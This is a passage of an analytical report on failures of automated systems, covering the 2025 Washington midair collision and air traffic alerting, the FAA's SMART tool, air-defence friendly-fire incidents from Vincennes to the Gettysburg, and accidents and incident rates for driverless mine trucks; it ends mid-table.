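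One controller was handling both the helicopters and the aeroplanes, though the tower could have split the work between two people. The controller told investigators that the traffic had felt a little overwhelming earlier, and that they had considered asking for a split until a helicopter left the area. Traffic then built up again. In the last two minutes the controller was responsible for as many as 12 aircraft, and there were 29 radio transmissions. An assistant was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The supervisor had been in that role for more than two hours without a break, because the limits that protect controllers did not apply to supervisors. The supervisor did not notice that the traffic was increasing.

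The conflict alert sounded 26 seconds before the collision. About six seconds later, the controller asked the helicopter's crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. A crew member pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds, blocking the words "pass behind". The instructor pilot said they had the aircraft in sight, but had probably picked out the wrong lights when the controller first mentioned the jet. The controller approved the crew's request to keep clear by eye. The rules called for an urgent safety alert with an instruction to turn, climb or descend, and the NTSB concluded that such an alert could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision.

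The alert gave the controller little help. The software uses three methods to detect conflicts, some based on where aircraft are heading and some on where they are now, but it produces the same sound and flashing letters whichever method triggers it. Controllers at the tower heard it often, including for aircraft that were already moving apart. In the half hour before the collision, it was audible during 18 of their transmissions. The NTSB cites research by Allendoerfer and colleagues (2007), who examined 607 such alerts. Controllers did not respond to 44% of those near airports, and when they did act, they had usually done so before the alert. An estimated 81% to 87% of alerts are a nuisance. The investigators recommended alerts that show how serious each conflict is. This would be more useful than making the alerts louder, and it would avoid raising the threshold, which might remove a real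 warning.

TCAS gave the jet's pilots a traffic warning but no instruction to climb or descend, because it does not issue those instructions below about 900 feet during a landing. The aircraft collided at 278 feet. Designers set that limit when aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger false instructions to those landing. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would prevent many of these false instructions, but nobody lowered the limit. When investigators simulated the accident with newer equipment and a lower limit, the risk of collision fell by more than 90%.

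The newer equipment, ACAS X, uses probabilistic models of the kind Kochenderfer proposed in 2010. US studies suggest that the airliner version improves safety by 20% and produces 65% fewer alerts. It also uses the satellite-navigation positions that aircraft broadcast. A system with that information could have given the jet's crew their first alert 59 seconds before the collision, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The technical standard for the airliner version has existed since 2018, but no airline had a working system when the investigators reported. European regulators accepted it only in 2025, and no US rule requires airlines to switch.

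But the first cause the investigators listed was that the FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and failed to act on years of warnings about it. This supports the idea that accidents in automated systems often begin with decisions made long beforehand, although a helicopter route is not really automation, and mistakes on the night also mattered. The other half of that idea, that more of the victims will be outside the machine, does not fit aviation, since everyone who died in the two collisions was on board one of the aircraft.

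### SMART

Flow planning also played a part in Washington. Jets were arriving closer together than the tower had asked for, so controllers were sending some of them to a second runway, whose approach crossed the helicopter route. The regional approach centre had had software for spacing arrivals for at least ten years and had trained its staff to use it, but the FAA had never switched it on, citing its budget and other priorities.

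On 21 September 2026 the FAA launched a more ambitious planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), in a limited form at Washington's three main airports. The $875 million usually given as its price is the value of a 12-year contract that also covers a second platform for the FAA's national command centre, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*. The contractor, Air Space Intelligence, previously made similar software for airline dispatchers.

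SMART combines 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict hours, days or weeks ahead where traffic will exceed capacity. It then recommends small changes to schedules and routes. This is management by consent, because FAA staff review every recommendation and local managers can accept or reject its scheduling suggestions (MeriTalk, *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*). SMART is meant to reduce delays and cancellations rather than to improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

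In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said, "This is not about automating air traffic control," and added that the machine never makes a decision. That is accurate about separation, which remains entirely with controllers. But by the National Research Council's definition of automation, SMART does automate part of traffic management, because it analyses the data and proposes the action. How much the manager decides depends on whether anyone has time to check a recommendation drawn from 200 sources. The share of recommendations that managers reject would be one useful clue.

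Don Beyer, who represents the area around Reagan National in Congress, accused the FAA of using constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system on which lives depend. This overstates the direct danger, since controllers, conflict alerts and TCAS all remain in place, but there is an indirect one. If SMART wrongly predicts that an area has room for more traffic, a controller could end up with too many aircraft, and overload has already proved dangerous in Washington. Beyer's worries had eased somewhat by October, after he spoke with the head of the FAA, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026).

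The controllers' union complained more narrowly that it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so could not judge the effect on its members, according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Controllers will handle the resulting traffic and are well placed to notice a bad forecast, so leaving them out of the testing looks like a mistake.

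On launch day, older equipment caused more disruption than the new software. A circuit failed at the FAA's Philadelphia facility, and when staff tried to switch to the backup line, they found that a railway construction crew had accidentally cut it. Flights stopped across the Northeast. Unlike the two British computers, the two lines failed for separate reasons. Separate failures can overlap like this when nobody knows that the backup is already broken.

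The FAA does not appear to have published any results from SMART's first weeks, and the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, expected travellers to notice gradual improvement only by summer 2027. Software that separates aircraft by itself is further from routine use. In Britain, NATS and the Alan Turing Institute have been developing AI agents that direct simulated traffic in a digital copy of UK airspace. The nearest equivalent in service is the autopilot on some Airbus models, which can fly a TCAS manoeuvre without waiting for the pilot.

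## What has been delegated in guided missiles and air defence, and how has it failed?

Air defence crews have delegated most of the tracking of aircraft and missiles to computers, and some systems can also launch without a human command. In most of the well-known accidents, a crew or its computer mistook an airliner or a friendly jet for a threat. At Dhahran in 1991, a computer instead lost track of a real missile, and the battery never fired.

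### Three decisions

Before a missile hits anything, a person or a machine has to classify the track, authorise the launch and, once the missile is flying, choose which object it will hit. A military can automate any one of these decisions and leave the others to people.

Classification software uses preset criteria to label a track as, for example, "friend", "unknown" or "anti-radiation missile" (a missile that homes in on radar transmissions). Crews rely largely on these labels, so a wrong one can mislead them even when they have full authority over the launch.

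In semi-automatic mode, Patriot launches a missile only if an operator approves (management by consent), while in automatic mode it launches unless an operator intervenes (management by exception). Operators can also abort a missile in flight if they notice a mistake in time.

How much control people keep after launch depends on the type of missile. Some missiles home in on the reflection of a radar beam that the launching ship points at the target, so the ship's crew still influence what the missile hits. A fire-and-forget missile carries its own sensor, called a seeker, and steers towards whatever the seeker finds. Some loitering munitions circle over an area and send video to an operator, who picks the target. Others circle until they detect something that matches a type of target, so the person who launches them knows what kind of object they will hit, but not which one or when.

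### Telling friend from foe

In IFF, a ship or battery transmits a coded signal, and the aircraft's transponder replies automatically. Civil and military aircraft share one type of reply, which air traffic controllers also use. Military aircraft can also send other types, including an encrypted one that an enemy should not be able to imitate.

A correct encrypted reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply doesn't show that it is hostile. Its transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, or the equipment that sent the signal may be faulty.

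Crews can also check shared track data. Ships, batteries and aircraft exchange tracks over radio networks such as Link 16, and friendly aircraft use the network to report their own positions. A computer has to work out which of these tracks match the ones on its own radar. If it gets this wrong, one aircraft can appear as two, or one aircraft's label can end up on another. The data link and IFF can each make up for a failure in the other, but only if the crew know about the failure.

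### USS *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988

The US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the cruiser hit the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and weapons control, recorded its sensor data on tape. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) compared the tapes with what the crew had told each other.

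| | Aegis data | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Steady climb to 13,500 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| IFF | Civil code | Military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside a civil air corridor 20 miles wide | Veered off the route into an attack |
| Type of aircraft | Not something Aegis could determine | F-14 |

The IFF mistake probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield. An operator had set a console to listen for replies from that distance, and the setting did not follow the Airbus as it flew away. Radio waves were travelling unusually far that day, so the console could have picked up a reply from the ground.

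That single reply changed the track's label from "unidentified assumed hostile" to F-14. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer, thought this made little difference, because the captain would have had to treat an aircraft with the original label the same way. If Crowe was right, the starting assumption of hostility mattered more than the IFF error.

The mistake about height is harder to explain. One sailor repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending, although the readout on the sailor's own console should have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking their own console. The large screens that the senior officers shared could not show height in real time. Medical specialists suggested that the crew expected an attack and misread data that contradicted that expectation.

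*Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding's study of software in military accidents, describes another possibility. Aegis may have automatically replaced the airliner's track number with one that another ship was using, and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the airliner by its old number would have received a correct report of the Navy aircraft's descent instead.

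The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision and was concentrating on the gunboats. For air defence the captain used "command by negation", in which subordinates act unless the commander objects. This is management by exception applied to people, and it made the captain depend on the air warfare officer's reports. Even so, the captain held fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles, the distance at which the ship had said it would shoot, and turned the firing key only when the aircraft was at about half that distance.

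Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it would have been decisive. Crowe concluded that Aegis had performed as designed, but recommended that it clearly indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

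A Patriot battery protecting an air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not engage an Iraqi Scud missile because its computer was searching for the missile in the wrong place. The Scud hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers.

After detecting a possible Scud, Patriot predicted where it would appear next and examined only that part of the sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the system's clock, which counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. The computer converted this count into seconds, in effect by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, just as one third does in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut them short. The figures in GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) imply an error of about 0.0000000954 seconds for each tenth of a second counted.

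The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, which is 3,600,000 ticks. The accumulated error was therefore

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A missile travelling at 2,000 m/s covers about 687 metres in that time.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
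| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The GAO's table implies that a Scud travels at 2,000 m/s, but the accompanying text gives its speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 m/s. At the lower speed, the shift would be 576 metres. The conclusion is the same at either speed, because the system lost its target after about 20 hours of running and this battery had run for five times as long.

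The Army had known of the problem for two weeks. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which US commanders had declined to do because they feared it might shut the system down. On 11 February the Israeli data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The Army's Patriot office released corrected software five days later. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times", but did not specify a number of hours.

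Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. Officials gave no firmer instruction because they assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Engineers had designed Patriot to move around Europe and operate for a few hours in each place, but in Saudi Arabia the batteries mostly stayed put.

The corrected software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, the day before the attack, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). It did not reach Dhahran until 26 February. More human control over the launch would not have helped, because the system never showed the crew a Scud to fire at.

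### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an engineer at the main contractor explaining that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. But Scuds moved too fast for semi-automatic mode, and the Army came to rely on automatic mode after the 1991 war.

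On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew of two. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the rules allowed the battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence.

The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that Patriot's classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have used, which made it easier for a friendly jet to match them. The inquiry also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed and that the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. Ding reports that the inquiry put the crew's decision time at about one minute, which is longer than the ten-second veto period Cummings gives but still very short. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could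 confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or included it in crew training.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, injuring no one.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a human check. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. About a week later, this precaution contributed to the death of a US Navy pilot. Interference between radars had produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the battery was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile but did find the pilot's F/A-18.

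All three decisions went wrong in that accident. The computer classified a missile that didn't exist, an officer authorised a launch without meaning to, and the seeker picked an aircraft that nobody had chosen. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an F/A-18. The standby arrangement gave people control only if everyone remembered what the computer would do when they ended standby.

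The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, also examined the shootdowns. According to SpaceNews, the board found that Patriot operated largely autonomously, that crews had learned to trust its software, and that IFF "performed very poorly". Exercises had already exposed the IFF problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It recommended giving operators more control. Raytheon, which builds Patriot, responded that the board had confirmed the system performed as designed.

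The task was difficult because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. By the board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles. A system that recognised every missile but mistook one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile would raise 41 false alarms and nine correct ones. Its error rate would have to fall to about one in 4,600 for correct alarms to match false ones. In practice, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, by Hawley's count. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, but this includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot never fired.

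Hawley puts much of the blame on how the Army prepared its crews. After 1991 it reduced their training and used less experienced operators, even though automatic mode required them to understand the system better. Training emphasised fixed drills over recognising when the computer might be wrong. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Hawley wrote a working paper on the dangers of automating air defence in 1992, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team later said he had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

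After the second shootdown, the Air Force took the launch decision away from the Patriot batteries by requiring its own approval for every launch. Hawley considers this too slow for many ballistic missiles. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested in that war. Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, estimated that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives, which is a reason to fix its identification problems without making it too slow to use.

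### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Both ships were expecting attacks by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The first missile destroyed a jet after its crew of two had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. *Gettysburg* also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it, according to Task & Purpose.

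The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. The cruiser's Link 16 connection had been deteriorating for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. Its IFF equipment had also malfunctioned repeatedly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know IFF was not working. A helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead also had problems.

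The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". Sailors thought all friendly aircraft had landed, so they took the two jets for anti-ship missiles. Investigators partly attributed the error to an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, Air Force Times reported. Because the crew didn't know IFF had failed, they could mistake the lack of a reply for information about the aircraft, and they didn't have that reason to look for other evidence.

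Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain, the officer on duty who could have intervened, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. An immediate order might not have saved the first jet, because *Gettysburg* fired both missiles within about a minute, but it would have protected any other aircraft the crew had misidentified.

*Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. A shortage of Navy refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser's crew had not helped plan that night's air strikes and did not understand when aircraft would leave and return.

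The Navy's public accounts differ in emphasis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to poor joint training, weak cohesion and sailors' failure to challenge mistakes, and does not mention IFF or Link 16. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the accident. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, but it also lists the IFF malfunction among the causes. The accounts that include the IFF problem seem more accurate. The investigators still concluded that the captain had enough information to avoid firing.

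### When a pilot fires

On 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. The first official statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed Kuwaiti air defences, and many people suspected a Patriot battery.

Later reports suggested that a pilot had shot down the three US F-15Es. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites the Wall Street Journal's sources, who said that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait's airspace. ThePrint's *Not Patriot air defence system but Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down 3 American* (2026) quotes a former US Air Force pilot who found it hard to see how anyone could mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft.

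Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in September that the Congressional Research Service lists the loss of three US F-15Es as friendly fire. The military does not appear to have published final findings on who fired or why.

Another case followed on 4 December 2026, when the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. In a preliminary assessment, the military attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). It is not yet clear whether anything hit the jet.

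If the reports about Kuwait are right, a pilot misidentified friendly aircraft, as Patriot did in 2003, and did so three times in one engagement. Removing automatic launch would therefore not end friendly fire. But these cases can't show whether people or computers make this mistake more often. For that, we would need to know how many friendly aircraft each could have misidentified in comparable conditions.

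### Maven and the Minab school

A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children during the same war. This was an attack on a ground target, but it raises a question about identification similar to the one in air defence. US forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI targeting software. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Officials quoted in the press blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

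Palantir denies there is any evidence of a fault in its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that people make the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in this strike.

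These accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. Software can work as designed on out-of-date information, and a person can then approve the result. A driverless truck can likewise follow an old map correctly. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, although many people can review targets at once and may have prepared some earlier. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders can't tell how much anyone checked this target or whether Maven proposed it.

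### Crews or software developers?

Ding argues that investigators focus on the last few minutes before an accident and overlook how the military bought and developed the software. The US military has usually used a "waterfall" process, in which officials settle the requirements, contractors build the system, and operators try it near the end, when changes are expensive. According to Ding, this process produces confusing displays, leaves some hazards undiscovered and makes known faults hard to correct.

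The argument competes with two older theories. "Normal accidents" theory holds that complex systems with little slack will inevitably fail in unexpected ways. Research on high-reliability organisations holds that experienced crews and a strong safety culture can prevent most such failures.

The *Vincennes* evidence gives Ding some support. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, told Ding that in the 1970s he had argued for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crowe recommended something similar after 290 people had died. Jaffe was speaking decades later, but there is earlier evidence that the Navy had not tested Aegis realistically. Government auditors who interviewed officials before the shootdown found that crews could often guess when and from where a test threat would come. But two members of the crew could have checked consoles where the correct height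 was available, so a better display would have made the mistake less likely without ruling it out.

Dhahran fits less well than Ding suggests. The developers were out of touch with the soldiers, since officials in Alabama did not know how long batteries were running. But the process was not rigid. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the conflict and corrected the clock error within five days of receiving the Israeli data. Ding says the Army did not prioritise the correction, whereas officials told the GAO that wartime transport delayed it. Either way, a clear instruction to restart the computer every few hours would probably have saved the soldiers.

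The argument is strongest for the 2003 shootdowns, because tests and exercises had revealed the identification problems years before anyone died. Hawley, whom Ding cites extensively, agrees that late testing made Patriot's design hard to change. But Hawley also blames the Army for shortening training and trusting automatic mode, which were decisions about how to use the system after it was built. In the F/A-18 shootdown, better training might have prevented the fatal order, and a better-designed system would not have fired when it was set to "ready".

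*Gettysburg* is a useful test of Ding's theory because Ding did not use the case to develop it. The theory would predict faults in IFF software across the fleet, but the lack of joint training and the failure to order a cease-fire fit the research on high-reliability organisations better.

The choice of cases is also a problem. Ding examines three accidents, including a 2017 collision involving a US destroyer with confusing touch-screen steering, and one success. The waterfall process was the military's normal method, so almost any system that had an accident would have been developed that way, as would many that never had one. The success was flight-planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an outage within 12 hours, but this was a single operation, and the software scheduled aircraft rather than identifying targets. Ding makes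 a good case that investigators should examine contracts and early designs as well as crews, but showing that the waterfall process causes more accidents would require comparing accident rates between similar systems developed in different ways.

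## How do driverless mine trucks work, and are they safer?

Unlike the air defence cases, mining has published incident rates for machines and people doing the same job. Driverless trucks have clearly made mines safer for the people who used to drive them, but it is harder to tell how much they protect people who still work nearby. Published comparisons range from about 10% to about 90% fewer incidents, largely because the people who made them counted different things.

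### How the trucks find their way

A driverless truck uses satellite signals to find its position. A fixed receiver at a precisely surveyed point in the mine measures the error in those signals so that the trucks can correct for it. Each truck follows a set course on the mine's digital map, which staff must update as the ground changes.

*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) describes trucks that reversed over windrows, the banks of earth that mark the edge of a road or dump. The trucks' sensors detected the banks, but nobody had surveyed them and added them to the map. Staff saw no obstacle on the map, so they overrode the warning.

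The control software keeps the trucks apart by reserving a stretch of road ahead of each one, called its permission line, and letting no other driverless truck enter it. Railways similarly keep a train out of a section of track until the train ahead has left it.

People driving other vehicles also have to keep out of the trucks' permission lines, but the software can't make them. Their vehicles carry equipment that reports the vehicle's position, and a screen in the cab shows the driver nearby trucks and those trucks' permission lines. The software projects a safety bubble around each of these vehicles and stops any driverless truck whose path would cross it. A vehicle without this equipment may enter the area only with an escort that has it.

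The trucks use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to detect obstacles that aren't on the map. The trucks that Pascoe and colleagues studied in the years up to 2018 could not tell a tumbleweed from a road divider or an unequipped vehicle. Sensors seem to have improved. One Chinese company says its trucks can identify a 10 cm rock from 40 metres away, according to *矿山生产向绿向智转型 无人驾驶矿卡海内外订单纷至沓来* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster (央视网). But Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard that detection worked poorly in reverse and that trucks had hit obstacles behind them.

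A truck that loses contact with the radio network stops. That is usually the safest response, but a heavy truck needs room to do it:

stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a truck takes one second to respond, and braking slows it by 2 m/s every second on a dry road but 1 m/s on a wet one. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, it needs 42 metres to stop on the dry road and 73 on the wet one. At 20 km/h, it needs 21 metres on the wet road.

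Human drivers slow down when it rains and warn each other about slippery stretches. The driverless trucks couldn't detect that a road was wet, so people had to add a lower speed limit to the map. In the early days the new limit could itself cause a slide, because a truck doing 60 km/h braked abruptly when it reached a 20 km/h zone. Trucks also braked immediately when they lost their network connection, and they often slid out of their lanes.

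### Jimblebar, 16 August 2014

During a night shift at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, a controller directed a driverless truck to turn right at a junction and loop round to an excavator. The junction and the loop existed in the control software, but nobody had marked the junction on the ground or told drivers what it was for. A water cart, a tanker that sprays the roads to keep dust down, was coming the other way. Its driver realised too late that the truck was about to turn across the road. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h when it detected the water cart, and it could not stop before they collided. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the driver had minor injuries and the truck was significantly damaged.

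The water cart had an awareness screen, and the regulator listed the driver's incomplete knowledge of the truck's path as a contributory cause. The regulator also criticised how the mine planned and assigned roads in the control system. This second criticism seems more important, because there was no visible junction and the driver, who was steering a heavy vehicle in the dark, relied mainly on the screen for warning.

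Other drivers have had trouble with the screen. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a water cart driver who saw an approaching truck on the screen in 2016, decided there was enough room to turn, and collided with it. Another driver misread a truck's location in 2019 and stopped three metres from it. A third was looking down at the screen, which was between the front seats, while approaching a junction. The vehicle and the truck stopped about four metres apart.

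### The trucks that restarted, 29 December 2019

Five years later, two driverless trucks at another open pit in Western Australia drove off as workers were about to board them. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), the state regulator's account, gives this sequence:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and some vehicles lost contact with the network.
2. The system kept a safety bubble around the vehicles that had lost contact.
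3. Two driverless trucks stopped because of these bubbles. They still had contact themselves and were in "exception" mode, a temporary halt that ends when the way is clear.
4. Staff believed that these trucks had lost contact too and could not restart by themselves. They sent two operators to drive them away manually, and gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area.
5. As the operators were about to board, someone deactivated the last vehicle that had lost contact. Its bubble disappeared, so the two trucks returned to their last command, sounded their horns twice and moved forward.

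One operator got into the cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

Only the trailer broke. The trucks responded to its failure by stopping for vehicles that had lost contact, and when the obstruction cleared, they gave a warning before moving off. Haight and Burgess-Limerick concluded that all the systems had functioned as designed.

The operators were in danger because they mistook a waiting truck for one that was out of action. Each truck had lights showing its mode, but the operators did not notice them, and the regulator thought earlier network problems might have made the operators less wary. The trucks did not detect anyone about to board. The mistake was easy to make, and even the short summary in the regulator's database describes both trucks as having lost communication.

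A similar gap in information caused a collision in October 2018, again without anything having broken. A worker restarted a driverless truck that had stopped on a ramp and drove it manually into the path of a passing truck. The restarted truck took some time to begin broadcasting its position, so the other truck received it too late.

A restart also caused trouble at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019. A reversing truck lost its connection and stopped. When the connection returned, the truck's lidar detected a parked truck behind it. It stayed still at first, but then reversed into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick think there was clearly an error of some kind.

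At the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, an excavator operator lowered the bucket and left the cab during a network failure. The connection returned while the operator was on the way back, and a driverless truck reversed into the excavator. The state's chief inspector of coal mines found no defect in the equipment, according to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly. Jason Hill, a mining union representative, argued that no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground nearby.

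Hill's rule would have protected the people at Goonyella and those boarding the trucks in 2019. Applying it to every halt would be awkward, because driverless trucks often stop for passing vehicles and someone would have to check the area each time. Requiring a check after a network failure, or whenever someone leaves a cab, would reduce production much less.

### Western Australia's records

Haight and Burgess-Limerick reviewed the summaries of incidents reported to Western Australia's regulator between January 2010 and May 2021. They found 53 that involved autonomous haul trucks.

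| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Crewed vehicle entered a truck's permission line | 18, including 7 collisions |
| Truck lost traction on a wet road | 10 |
| Mechanical or electrical fault | 10 |
| Other | 15 |

The first category makes drivers of crewed vehicles look responsible for most of the trouble, which is only partly fair. It includes the 2014 collision, in which the water cart driver strayed into a permission line at an unmarked junction. But in January 2018, a driver went straight through a junction without giving way and passed less than ten metres from a truck that had braked. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver was relying on the truck to stop, and point out that the same behaviour on a slippery road could kill someone.

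Two of the trucks that lost traction hit other driverless trucks. In one case, at Jimblebar in March 2019, an unloaded truck slid into the path of a loaded one during heavy rain. They were travelling at about 14 and 27 km/h. A regulator told ATN, a transport news outlet, that BHP had not applied its speed restrictions because the weather had changed suddenly.

Another truck slid down a ramp in May 2018, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side. A driver in the cab could have been badly hurt. But Haight and Burgess-Limerick think an alert, experienced driver might well have noticed the wet road and slowed down. Automation may therefore make this kind of slide more likely while greatly reducing the chance that someone is injured.

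The "Other" category includes a lightning strike on a truck, three incidents that happened while someone was driving manually, and one in which a check driver apparently switched a truck to manual mode by accident 15 seconds before it ran up a windrow.

Other driverless mining machines have also been involved in collisions. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019, a semi-automated bulldozer reversed into an excavator and kept pushing against it as it continued toward its programmed coordinates. The bulldozer stopped after about 14 seconds. The excavator's operator was unhurt. The mine had a rule against crewed machines working in an active bulldozer's lane, but no collision avoidance system was operating.

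The regulator's records help explain how accidents happen, but they can't show whether driverless trucks are safer. They cover only incidents that companies had to report, and they don't include the hours the trucks worked.

### Why the incident rates disagree

Several comparisons do take account of hours or compare mines with each other.

| Comparison | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pascoe and colleagues, by type of truck | All recorded haul truck incidents at Jimblebar, financial years 2014 to 2018 | 968 per million hours for crewed trucks, 866 for driverless |
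| Pascoe and colleagues, by year | Both types of truck together at Jimblebar | 589 per million hours in 2014, 51 in 2018 |
| BHP | Collisions at Jimblebar and at BHP's mines without driverless trucks | 75% fewer at Jimblebar |
| Rio Tinto | Near misses involving trucks at its surface mines | 2.76 per million truck hours at crewed sites, 0.27 at autonomous ones |

The first comparison is the closest to like for like, because both types of truck worked at the same mine. Pascoe and colleagues found 566 incidents involving crewed trucks and 432 involving driverless ones in the mine's database. But in three-quarters of the driverless incidents, either a truck left its lane (190) or the system detected a possible collision with another machine (135). A driver who briefly drifts out of lane probably doesn't report it.

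The rates imply that the crewed trucks worked about 585,000 hours (566 ÷ 968 per million) and the driverless trucks about 499,000. These hours let us calculate rates for narrower categories.

| Incidents per million hours at Jimblebar | Crewed trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries | 233 | 6 |
| Contact with another machine | 231 | 64 |
| Hazard from light vehicles | 26 | 10 |
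| Hazard from clean-up machines | 5 | 132 |

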